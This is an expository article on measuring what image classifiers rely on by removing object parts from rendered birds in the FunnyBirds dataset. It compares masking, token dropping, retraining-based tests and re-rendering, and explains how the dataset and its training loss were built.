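# Removing object parts in rendered images to measure what an image classifier relies on

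## What removing a part can tell us about a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and nobody specifies which features they should use. One way to find out what a trained classifier relies on is to remove something from the image and see how the output changes. This is hard to do cleanly in a photograph, because something has to fill the hole where, say, the beak was. A computer-rendered image avoids this problem because the renderer can redraw the scene from its 3D description without the beak.

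*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) presents a collection of rendered images of invented bird species that differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. As an invented example, suppose a classifier gives a picture of one of these birds a score of 9 for its correct species, but only 4 when the same bird is shown in the same pose without its beak. The beak then contributed 5 points to the score. If the bird still scores 8 without its feet, the beak matters more to this classifier than the feet do. Robin Hesse used this comparison between beak and feet to illustrate the method in Computer Vision News (2023). So far, researchers have used such measurements mainly to check explanation methods, which estimate what a classifier relied on. In the schematic figure that opens the *FunnyBirds* paper, the beak's importance is 0.61 when measured by removing it, and the explanation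 method being tested estimates it at 0.47.

### The basic terms

The score in the example is a logit, the raw number that a classifier computes for each class before converting the numbers into probabilities. A classifier that covers fifty species computes fifty logits for every image and predicts the species with the highest one. The target class is the one whose logit the experimenter tracks, here the bird's true species. It has to stay the same throughout the comparison, because removing a beak can lower the logit of one species and raise that of another.

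An intervention is a deliberate change to one thing while everything else stays fixed. For the bird, the beak goes, and the pose, the lighting and the background remain. "Everything else" refers to the scene, though, and objects in a scene can hide one another. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, added a green box to rendered birds and noted that in one image the box covered much of the beak, so a change to one object also weakened the evidence for another. Writing f(x) for the target logit of image x, the measured influence of a part p is

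f(x) − f(x without p),

which in the opening example is 9 − 4 = 5.

An attribution map explains a classifier's output by giving each pixel a relevance score for its contribution. People usually view it as a heat map over the image. *SIC* (2025), which introduces a classifier with built-in explanations, includes such a map for one of the rendered birds. The map assigns most of the relevance to the tail and less to the wings, beak, eyes and legs.

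The quality of such a map depends on its faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. If the map with the bright tail is faithful, removing the tail should lower the target logit more than removing the beak.

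### Why explanations have no answer key

A bird classifier's predictions are easy to check because somebody knows the species in every picture. There is no comparable list of how much the beak truly matters to the classifier. An expert couldn't make one by looking at the images because, as Hesse and colleagues point out, people cannot directly judge whether an explanation of a complex network is correct.

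In one sense, the network itself is a complete account of how it classifies, since every weight and every step from pixels to logits can be inspected. But nobody can take all of that in, so an explanation has to be shorter than the network and leave something out. Rudin (2018) wrote in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, "Explanations must be wrong." A completely faithful explanation would equal the model, and then nobody would need the model. Rudin concluded that people should build models simple enough to understand for high-stakes decisions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which concerns language models, draws a milder conclusion from the same observation. It argues that, because an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information by definition, it is unproductive to keep using counterexamples to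 show that particular methods are not perfectly faithful.

Hesse and colleagues estimate an approximation of the model's causal structure by intervening on the image, and accept that this simplification loses some detail. For the test that removes one part at a time, they assume a simplified model that processes each part individually, and they acknowledge that the real network may not work this way. Their "ground truth" is therefore measured on the real network but interpreted using a simplified model of it.

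Whether a test keeps only the part an explanation names or removes that part can change which explanation scores better. Suppose a classifier gives the target class 10 points if the beak or the tail is present (having both adds nothing) and 1 more point for the wings, so a complete bird scores 11. One explanation names the beak as the important part, and another names the wings. If the test keeps only the named part, the beak explanation does better, because the beak alone scores 10 and the wings alone score 1. If the test removes the named part, the wings explanation does better, because removing the wings lowers the score to 10, while removing the beak leaves it at 11, since the tail still earns the 10 points. Researchers use both tests, calling the first sufficiency and the second comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations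 in opposite orders, but they don't conclude that either test is broken. In their view, everybody shares the requirement of faithfulness but nobody has fully specified it, and whoever picks a test has to justify that choice by what the explanation is for.

The same invented classifier shows the limits of removing one part at a time. Its score stays at 11 when only the beak or only the tail is removed, but falls to 1 when both are. The beak's measured influence is therefore zero, which is correct for removing the beak alone but does not prove that the classifier makes no use of beaks.

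Removal tests also measure only a network's outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation also matches the model's internal mechanism step by step. Removing parts from a bird gives evidence about the model's behaviour, but two networks could respond identically to every possible removal and still compute their logits in different ways.

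Even so, we learn more from an intervention than from comparing outputs on ordinary inputs. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a rule based on race could reproduce most of the model's predictions even though the model doesn't use race. While the features stay correlated, we can't detect this error by checking whether the predictions agree, but we can by changing one feature and holding the others fixed.

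### Two meanings of ground truth

Suppose that every bird of one species has a hooked beak and a red tail, and that no other species has either. A classifier trained on images of birds might learn to identify this species by its tail alone. It would still label every complete bird correctly, so its accuracy would not show that it doesn't use the beak.

In the data, the beak identifies the species as well as the tail does, but the trained model doesn't rely on the beak. Removing the beak leaves the target logit at 9, while removing the tail lowers it to, say, 2. An explanation that highlights the beak would therefore be wrong about the classifier, even though the beak does identify the species. An evaluation based on the dataset's design would wrongly count that explanation as correct.

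In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two meanings of ground truth. It can refer to the process that generates the data, in which certain features are responsible for the label, or to the features that actually influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationships. They choose the second meaning, which is also what part removal measures, since the drop is calculated entirely from the model's own outputs. The model therefore does not have to perform well. One of their classifiers, for outlines of the rendered birds converted into time series, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 0.63, but they argue that the influence of each component is still well defined. That seems right, although the measurement then describes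 a mediocre classifier.

The two meanings can also differ because a model relies on features that don't define the class. Bareeva and colleagues made a ten-species version of the rendered-bird dataset and added background objects to half of the training images of one species, but to no images of the other species. They expected a model trained on these images to treat the objects as a shortcut for that species. The objects are not part of the bird, so a list of the features that define the species would omit them. Removing them from the scene and measuring how the logit changes would show whether the classifier had learned to rely on them.

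The distinction is older than the work on rendered birds. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) applied it to Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide a model's output among its input features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. The interventional version of the rule breaks the links between features, much as re-rendering separates the beak from the tail, and it gave body mass index no importance. The observational version keeps the correlations in the data, so it gave body mass index some importance even though the model never received it as an input.

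Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. An applicant refused a loan wants to know what to change, so the bank's actual model matters. On data from a peer-to-peer lender, adjusting the features that the interventional scores ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much further than adjusting those that the observational scores ranked highest. A biologist looking for genes that govern the response to a drug, however, is not interested in one particular model. When Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, the observational scores recovered more of the 40. By the same reasoning, part removal suits someone who wants to know whether a bird classifier will fail when a branch hides the tail, but a classifier that uses only tails reveals little about how two species differ.

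*ExplainerPFN* (2026) still describes the tension between being true to the model and being true to the data as well known, and presents a method for people who have a model's predictions but no access to the model. If they cannot run the model on new inputs, their explanations can only be true to the data. Part removal does require running the model on new inputs, but an image of a beakless bird may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Hesse and colleagues dealt with this by including birds with missing parts in the training images.

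### Why parts and not pixels

Most earlier tests of explanation methods removed pixels or square patches. Hesse and colleagues argue for removing object parts instead. Their first reason is that explanations exist to help people understand a model, so a test should use the units people think in. Someone asked how they recognised a flamingo might mention its curved beak and pink wings, but would not cite a set of pixels.

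The rule for dividing up the bird is that the parts should be as fine as possible, but each must correspond to an existing word and attach to the body, so that removing one part never leaves another floating in the air. This yields five removable parts (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail), and the body always stays.

The paper explicitly assumes that humans think in concepts rather than pixels. It supports this with psychology literature on categorisation but does not test it on people reading explanations. The one human expert in its experiments classified the birds, with 97.4% accuracy, to show that the task was solvable. The assumption is plausible for people, but it isn't evidence about classifiers, which need not divide a bird into the parts English has names for. A classifier might depend on the colour of the beak and hardly at all on its shape, or on the edge where wing meets body. Removing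 the beak removes both its colour and its shape, so the drop in the logit can't be used to separate their effects. Rudin similarly objected that attribution maps show where in the image a network finds its evidence but not what the network does with it.

The second reason is that part scores make different kinds of explanation comparable. A pixel-level test suits attribution maps, but other methods, ProtoPNet for instance, explain a prediction by showing patches of training images that resemble patches of the new image. Both kinds of output can be converted into one score per part. In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024), for example, adding up the values of a map inside each part of a bird gives 488 for the beak, 371 for the legs and 74 for the eyes. A threshold then classes the beak and legs as important, but not the eyes.

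This part of the case needs no theory of human concepts, and is probably the stronger of the two for testing purposes. But it requires choosing how to turn each kind of explanation into part scores. Hesse and colleagues concede that there may be no single correct way to do this, and advise caution when comparing different types of explanation. The part scores and the measured drops are also in different units. A beak score of 488 is a sum of map values, while the drops are in logits, so only the order of the parts can sensibly be compared.

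## Choosing a way to remove something from an image

When an experimenter deletes a beak from an image, the classifier's output depends on what replaces the beak as well as on its absence. The replacement can produce an out-of-distribution image, one so unlike the training images that the classifier's response may be arbitrary. The drop f(x) − f(x without p) then combines the loss of the part's evidence with the effect of the image's strangeness, so it doesn't show how large each effect is. The second effect can be very large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the mean colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered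 in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, so the first network must have failed mainly because such images were unfamiliar to it.

### Masking with a colour or a blur

The simplest method is to choose the pixels to remove, overwrite them and run the classifier again. Researchers usually fill the region with black, the mean colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the region, and some have a generative model paint in plausible content. Those who mask with a plain colour assume that the classifier will respond as if nothing were there.

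There is little reason to expect the filler to be neutral. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) points out that its edges create sharp contrasts that the model never learned to process. The filler also has a colour, so if one species has a red beak and another has a black one, blacking out the red beak may give the classifier evidence for the wrong species.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, called the resulting distortion missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared two networks of similar size as they removed more and more 16-by-16-pixel patches. For ResNet-50 (26 million parameters), they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer (22 million parameters), they left the patches out of the input, which this type of network allows. They removed patches in random order, most salient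 first, and least salient first, using the same salience ranking for both networks.

When half of each image was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, so losing relevant evidence is unlikely to be the main cause. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the predicted classes were unrelated to the original ones. ViT-S kept its predictions until much more of the image was removed, and when they did change, it tended to predict a related class. For one photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing, while ViT-S's only wrong prediction was a sea slug.

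This comparison changes both the type of network and the method of removal, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with blacked-out patches. It showed less bias than ResNet-50, but more than when the patches were left out. Both the network and the removal method therefore affect the bias.

Missingness bias can make a test of explanations useless. LIME, an explanation method, estimates each image region's contribution by switching regions off in many random combinations. When Jain and colleagues masked the regions that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50, the predictions changed about as fast as when they masked random regions, so the test couldn't distinguish a LIME explanation from a random one. LIME's output also depended on the filler. Across eight filler colours, its top-ranked regions for ResNet-50 agreed hardly more than random selections would.

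Blurring the removed regions reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Jain and colleagues could also still roughly recognise what was in images they had blurred completely. A classifier may be able to do the same, which would make the measured drop too small.

Blacking out patches still distorts predictions in more recent work. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to detect tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out irrelevant patches, its predictions shifted towards "healthy" even though the tumours remained visible. To reduce this bias, they leave the network unchanged and replace its logits z with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that predictions on masked images match those on the intact images. They report that the method consistently reduces the bias and often works as well as fixes that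 need more computation. It is less suited to measuring the influence of parts, because the drops in score would be computed from the corrected logits, and the correction is trained to restore the original prediction even when the mask has covered the evidence.

Nielsen and colleagues avoid masking by adding a scaled-down copy of the attribution map to the image and measuring how far accuracy falls. The image stays close to the original, but the test measures how sensitive the classifier is to slight changes in the beak's pixels, not how it responds when the beak is gone. The test also seems likely to favour gradient-based maps, since a gradient is by definition the direction in which small changes affect the output most.

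### Dropping tokens from a vision transformer

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides filters across a complete grid of pixels, so it can't accept an image with a hole in it. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The tokens then pass through self-attention layers, in which each token draws information from the others. These layers can process any number of tokens.

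Jain and colleagues remove a region by dropping its tokens after this conversion but before the first self-attention layer, when no other token contains information about the region yet. The remaining tokens keep their positions. This needs no filler, but it assumes that a network trained on complete sets of tokens responds sensibly to incomplete ones. Jain and colleagues checked this by training a second ViT-S with half of the tokens dropped at random. When they removed patches, its predictions changed about as often as the original's, so the extra training had made little difference. Training ResNet-50 with patches blacked out in the same way changed its behaviour considerably.

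More recent studies have adopted the method. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, look for predictions that depend on something outside the object, such as a watermark. They use ViT-B/16, which divides an image into 196 tokens, and drop one token at a time. The influence of token k is

Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ,

where ŷ is the network's confidence in the correct class and ŷ₋ₖ is its confidence without that token. This is the same subtraction as for bird parts, with confidence in place of the logit.

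Kang and colleagues say that dropping tokens avoids missingness bias because the shortened input stays within the model's natural input space. They base this largely on experiments by Jain and colleagues, which show only that a model's predictions remain sensible when tokens are missing. A network trained on sets of 196 tokens never received a set of 195 during training, but the evidence is probably sufficient to justify removing a single token.

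*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) uses a variant that keeps the token but zeroes its columns in the attention matrices, so that the other tokens can't draw on it. The experimenters never did this to the global tokens because hiding them caused a massive drop in performance. Global tokens belong to no particular patch, so such a drop wouldn't measure how much the classifier relies on any region of the image.

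The main limitation for object parts is that tokens are square. A beak may cover one token and small areas of three others. Jain and colleagues drop every token that overlaps the region, which for a beak would also remove some of the face and the background. Dropping one token at a time may leave enough of the beak in neighbouring tokens to keep the score high.

### Retraining on masked images

If a classifier fails on masked images because they are unfamiliar, one can train a classifier on masked images. Hooker and colleagues used this idea to test explanation methods in ROAR (Remove and Retrain). They use an explanation method to compute a trained classifier's attribution map for every training and test image. In each image they replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 10%, with the mean colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure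 its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this for larger shares of the pixels, up to 90%. An explanation method does well if accuracy falls steeply, because it has apparently found the pixels that carry the information.

Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features helped to predict the label. They deleted the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, as if the important features had been deleted first, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless features were gone.

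The drawback of ROAR is that it tests newly trained networks rather than the classifier that the maps explain. The maps determine which pixels are removed, so each explanation method needs its own altered training set and new network at every deletion level. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets, including those for a variant that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each. They acknowledge that the new networks are not the original one, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original as well.

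This argument doesn't help when accuracy fails to fall. The earlier classifier used a species' red tail and ignored its equally distinctive beak, so a correct explanation would highlight only the tail. If the experimenter deletes the tail from every image and trains a new network, that network can learn to use the beak. Accuracy then stays high, so the correct explanation scores poorly. An explanation that wrongly highlighted both parts would score better. Hooker and colleagues recognize that redundant features delay the fall in accuracy, and they test several deletion levels to detect this delay. These tests can show that the data contain redundant features, but not which of them the original classifier used.

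The shape of the mask can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A reasonable attribution map marks the object, so the mask falls on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A retrained network can still infer the class from the mask's position after the object is removed. Accuracy stays high, so the map gets a poor score. Something similar would happen if a map traced a bird's beak exactly, because a hooked beak would leave a hooked patch of filler.

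Rong and colleagues describe this leakage using mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side limits how accurately a retrained network can classify the masked images. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is the information the remaining pixels give about the class once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. I(C; M) is the information the mask gives by itself. The subtracted term can cancel out I(C; M), but it is zero if the mask can be recovered from the image, which is nearly always possible when every removed pixel has the same colour.

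The leakage is substantial. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one explanation method. A network trained on the full images reached 85%.

Rong and colleagues reduced the leakage by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, which made the masks harder to detect. Before this change, eight explanation methods were ranked in unrelated orders depending on whether the most relevant or the least relevant pixels were deleted first, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With the new filler, the correlation was 0.61. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two deletion orders. The team therefore dropped retraining, which cut the computing time by about 99%, and called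 the resulting test ROAD.

The shape of the mask still affects both ROAR and ROAD. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred attribution maps before using them to delete pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, probably because blurred maps delete solid areas instead of scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, deleting a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 70.99% accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same total area left it with 28.15%, even though neither mask was based on a classifier.

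A different kind of retraining avoids much of this. Jain and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, without using any explanation method. This reduced the missingness bias, and the masking test could then distinguish LIME's explanations from random ones. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, do something similar with single patches on ImageNet. They prove that a mask placed independently of the class cannot leak the class, but add that a mask based on the image's content could. This is a problem for masking parts, because a mask that covers only a beak has the shape of a beak.

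### Rendering the scene again

A rendered image of a bird is made from a 3D description that lists the bird's parts, its pose, the camera, the lights and the background objects. If the experimenter deletes the beak from this description and renders the scene again, the pixels that showed the beak now show whatever was behind it. The new image has no filler colour, mask edge or beak-shaped outline.

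Removing a bird's tail also shortens its silhouette, and a classifier may respond to the silhouette as well as to the tail's colour. The drop in the logit includes both effects. This is less of a concern than a grey patch, since the tail does contribute to the silhouette.

Removing a wing also exposes the side of the body behind it, which can give the classifier evidence that was absent from the original image. Hesse and colleagues limit this problem in FunnyBirds by building every bird on the same neutral body, so the exposed surface doesn't indicate a particular species. Removing the wing may still reveal a background object.

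A beakless bird can be unfamiliar to the classifier even when it is rendered cleanly, so the FunnyBirds training images include birds with missing parts. Which parts are missing should not depend on the species. If one species lacked its beak more often than the others in the training images, a missing beak would become evidence for that species, and the image would leak class information even without a mask.

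The extra training has a drawback, because a classifier trained only on complete birds might rely on each part more or less than this one does. Unlike in ROAR, this training happens once, before anyone computes an explanation. Every explanation method then explains the same network, and the experimenter uses that network to measure the drops from removing parts.

### Removing a part or swapping it

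The renderer can also replace the beak with a different one. Suppose the bird that scored 9 when complete and 4 without its beak has a hooked beak, and scores 8 with a straight one. Removing the beak lowers the score by 5 points, but swapping it lowers the score by only 1, so this classifier relies heavily on the bird having a beak but hardly at all on the beak being hooked. If the bird scored 1 with the straight beak instead, swapping the beak would lower the score more than removing it, because the straight beak would count as evidence against the species.

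Removing a part measures how the classifier's output changes when the part is absent, while substitution measures how it changes when a particular alternative takes the part's place. Removal suits questions about hidden parts, but swapping beaks is a better way to find out how the classifier tells two similar bird species apart. Substitution also keeps the bird complete, so the image looks more like an ordinary training image, but the result depends on which replacement the experimenter chooses.

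Substitution can also change the correct answer. Each FunnyBirds species has a unique combination of parts, and if two species differed only in their beaks, swapping the beak would turn one into the other. A lower score for the original species would then be correct. More often the new combination would belong to no species, since the dataset uses only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations. Removal can't turn one species into another, because every species has all five parts, but it can leave a bird that fits several species equally well.

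### How the methods compare

Hesse and colleagues (2024) rated evaluation protocols on how well the altered images match the training images, on leakage, on whether they allow comparisons between models, and on whether they work with natural images. The table below rates removal methods on similar criteria, but replaces comparison between models with whether the same model is used throughout. Of these methods, only re-rendering removes a whole part cleanly, but it requires a 3D scene, which a photograph doesn't provide.

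| Method | Familiar to the model | No leakage | Same model throughout | Works on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with a fixed colour | No | The model has not learned to use the mask's shape, but may still respond to it | Yes | Yes |
| Blurring | Partly | No, some of the removed content remains | Yes | Yes |
| Dropping tokens | Mostly | No filler, though the gaps keep their positions | Yes | Yes, with vision transformers |
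| ROAR | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Training once on randomly placed masks | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the extra training | Yes, for patches but not parts |
| Re-rendering without the part | Yes, if the training images include birds with missing parts | Yes, if the omissions don't depend on the species | Yes | No |

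## Building the objects and training the classifier

A part-removal test needs objects whose parts can be removed cleanly and a classifier trained partly on incomplete objects. Hesse and colleagues produced both for FunnyBirds. They based the task on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species that researchers often use to test explanation methods, but designed their own birds.

### Parts and species

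Each part had to be as small as possible, have a name and attach to the body. This excludes a face, which would combine the beak with the eyes, so a drop in the logit would not show which of them mattered. It also excludes the front half of a beak, which has no name in English, and claws, which attach to the feet.

For each part, Hesse and colleagues modelled several variants by hand, which differ in shape, colour or both. There are 4 beaks, 3 types of eyes, 4 types of feet, 9 tails and 6 types of wings. Choosing one variant of each gives

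4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592

possible birds, and they drew 50 of these at random as species. With only nine tails for 50 species, the tail can't identify every species by itself. It still narrows the choice more than the eyes do, because each tail belongs to five or six species on average, and each type of eyes to sixteen or seventeen.

Each of the 2,592 possible birds differs from 21 others in exactly one part (8 have another tail, 5 have other wings, and so on). A random draw of 50 species contains 1,225 pairs, so we would expect about ten pairs to differ in only one part. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc et al., 2026) gives one such pair as an example, species 10 and 24, which differ only in their wings. Nobody can tell these two species apart if the wings are missing, and the training has to allow for that.

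### Rendering the images

Hesse and colleagues modelled the parts in Blender, a 3D modelling program, and rendered the scenes with Three.js, a JavaScript library for 3D graphics. For each scene, the program attaches the five parts of one species to the neutral body, adds background objects at random, and varies the lighting and viewpoint. The shading is cartoon-like, and a point light adds shadows and some depth.

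The team also tried more realistic scenes, with textured parts and photographs as backgrounds. They report, without giving figures, that the networks learned to ignore these additions and that the results hardly changed, so they kept the simpler scenes.

Because the viewpoint varies, some images do not show every part. If the body hides the tail, removing the tail changes few or no pixels, so the tail's measured influence in that image is close to zero, whatever the network has learned about tails. Ngo and colleagues give a rough idea of how often this matters. In their selection of complete birds, reading the parts perfectly would identify the species in 96% of images. The other 4% presumably hide a part needed to identify it.

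The renderer also produces a mask for each image, which marks the pixels that belong to each part and each background object. The program removes a part by deleting it from the 3D description, so this step doesn't require the mask. The masks are needed later, to add up the values that an attribution map assigns to the beak or the tail. Other researchers use them for networks that compare new images with stored examples called prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses the masks to check whether a prototype consistently matches the same kind of part, and *ProtoQuant* (2026) still uses FunnyBirds to compare networks of this type.

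The finished dataset has 50,000 training images (about 1,000 per species) and 500 test images (about 10 per species). It takes up about 1.6 GB. Since October 2023, Hesse and colleagues have also provided the rendering code, so others can make new versions.

To check whether ten test images per species were enough, Hesse and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation on 2,500 images, using three networks and two explanation methods. The overall explanation scores, which average several tests and run from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.009. Some of the individual test scores changed more. The score for keeping only the parts that an explanation names changed by up to 0.106, so a small difference between two methods on that test means little. They kept the smaller set to save computing time. RISE, an explanation method that runs the network on many randomly masked copies of each image, would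 need about 50 hours for 2,500 images on one high-end graphics processor.

### Training on incomplete birds

For half of the training images, the program removes a random number of the bird's parts, from zero to five. If all six numbers are equally likely, one sixth of these images stay complete, and about 42% of all training images (5/12) show a bird with at least one part missing, close to the 41% that Ngo and colleagues give. On the same assumption, about one training image in twelve shows only the body.

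An incomplete bird may fit several species, so a single label would be arbitrary. Hesse and colleagues instead treat every species that has all the remaining parts as correct, with equal weight. Write S(x) for the set of these species in image x, |S(x)| for their number, and p_c(x) for the probability that the network assigns to species c. The network computes the probabilities from its logits f_c(x) in the usual way:

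p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σₖ exp(f_k(x)),

where the sum covers all 50 species. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L(x) = −(1/|S(x)|) Σ ln p_c(x), summed over the species c in S(x).

For a complete bird, S(x) contains one species and the loss is the standard cross-entropy, −ln p_c(x). It approaches zero as the probability the network assigns to the correct species approaches 1.

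Now take a bird of species 24 without its wings. Species 10 fits the remaining parts equally well, so

L = −½ (ln p₁₀ + ln p₂₄).

This is smallest, at ln 2 or about 0.69, when the network assigns a probability of one half to each of species 10 and species 24. If it assigned 0.9 to species 10 and 0.1 to species 24, the loss would be 1.20. Swapping the two probabilities would give the same loss, even though the image does come from species 24.

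If all five parts are missing, every species fits. The loss becomes

L = −(1/50) (ln p₁ + … + ln p₅₀),

and its lowest possible value is ln 50, or about 3.91, when each species has a probability of 2%. If the network instead put half of its probability on one species and spread the rest evenly, the loss would rise to 4.51. In general, an image that fits k species can't have a loss below ln k, so the average training loss stays above zero even for a perfect network. The loss also leaves the level of the logits open. For a bare body, fifty logits of 0 and fifty logits of 7 give the same probabilities and the same loss.

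Averaging over the compatible species gives the right probabilities for every image. If each incomplete bird kept its original label instead, a network's best prediction for a new wingless bird of species 10 or 24 would still be one half for each species, because the removals are random and the species are about equally common. But the training images would have contradictory labels, and the network might memorise which label each image had.

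The way one labels missing parts can change what a network learns, as an experiment by Ngo and colleagues shows. They trained a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a bird's parts and then derives the species from them. They trained it on 40 species and tested it on another 10, whose individual parts had all occurred in training, but in different combinations. On the familiar species, it identified between 94% and 99% of each kind of part correctly. On the new species, it identified only 26% of the tails and 72% of the beaks correctly. Networks that received only a crop around one part got at least 98% right, so the images contained the information. The concept bottleneck model had apparently learned to infer much of the bird from the parts that usually occur together, which is possible because only 50 of the 2,592 combinations occur.

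The labels had encouraged this, because they listed all five parts of the species even when some were missing from the image. Ngo and colleagues then retrained the model using only the parts visible in each image, and used a second network to check which parts were present. Among unfamiliar birds for which the parts the model named matched exactly one species, that species was wrong 93% of the time before the change and 60% afterwards. These figures don't apply to the classifiers in the original FunnyBirds work, because those predict species rather than parts. Their loss avoids the labelling problem because it never requires the network to identify parts that are missing from the image.

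### Checking the birds and the backgrounds

The human expert misclassified 13 of 500 test images, an accuracy of 97.4%, so the species can be told apart, but not trivially. The networks did about as well or better. Rounded to whole percentages, ResNet-50 reached 100%, VGG16 (an older convolutional network) 99%, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 98%, and ProtoPNet, the lowest, 94%. These figures slightly overstate the networks' accuracy because Hesse and colleagues trained each network twice and kept the run with the higher test accuracy. On the larger test set, ResNet-50's accuracy differed by 1.2 percentage points, which must have been a drop because it was already near 100%.

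They also checked whether a bird's surroundings reveal its species. With all five parts removed, classification was no better than random guessing, which is 2% for 50 species, so they concluded that the background contains no information about the species. The strength of this evidence depends on the training labels of the classifier they used, which they don't specify. A network trained with the loss above should give a bare body equal probabilities whatever is behind it, so we would expect it to fail even if the background did reveal the species. A network trained to recover the original species from bare bodies would provide a stricter test. The conclusion is still very likely right, since the program places the background objects at random.

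A further test concerns whether the trained network responds to the background anyway. This matters because a network that is sensitive to the whole image would make a poor explanation look good. An attribution map could highlight everything and still include all the relevant parts. To rule this out, Hesse and colleagues remove one background object at a time and count the object b as unimportant if

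f(x) − f(x without b) < 0.05 · |f(x)|.

For a bird with a target logit of 9, the logit has to fall by less than 0.45. The share of unimportant objects was 87% for the B-cos network, which was designed to be easier to explain, and at least 99% for every other network.

This test can miss objects that matter. If removing an object raises the logit, the object counts as unimportant, even though it was lowering the logit. Two objects that provide the same evidence can also both count as unimportant. The 5% threshold also depends on the level of the logits. Adding 91 to all fifty logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, but a target logit of 9 would become 100, and a fall of 4 would then count as unimportant. The B-cos network used a different loss from the others, so its logits may be on a different scale, and I would not conclude much from the gap between 87% and 99% without further tests.

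### A classifier trained for the test

Hesse and colleagues therefore examine a classifier that they trained for this purpose. An existing bird classifier would have to be retrained on incomplete birds before anyone could measure it this way. A network trained only on complete birds could learn two or three parts that are enough to separate the species and ignore the rest. With incomplete birds in the training set, ignoring the feet raises the loss, because some images contain little else to go on. When the remaining parts still fit only one species, the loss is also lowest if the network is as certain as it would be for a complete bird. Both effects push the network to learn every part and to classify birds without relying on any particular one.

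The unusual training scheme is a minor problem for comparing explanation methods, because a method should describe whatever network it is applied to. Hesse and colleagues similarly argue that if a method can't accurately explain a network in this controlled setting with artificial images, it has a weakness worth knowing about. The training scheme is a much more serious problem for someone who wants to know which features an ordinary bird classifier uses. The networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs, so not everything they learned came from rendered birds.

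### Knowing the relevant object in advance

One way to avoid special training is to choose a task in which the relevant region is known beforehand, leaving the images and the classifier unchanged. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) did this in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, using questions about rendered images. The images come from the generator for CLEVR, a test of visual reasoning, and show 3 to 10 simple shapes on a grey surface. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object fits, so a correct answer should depend on that object. A different question about the same image makes a different object relevant.

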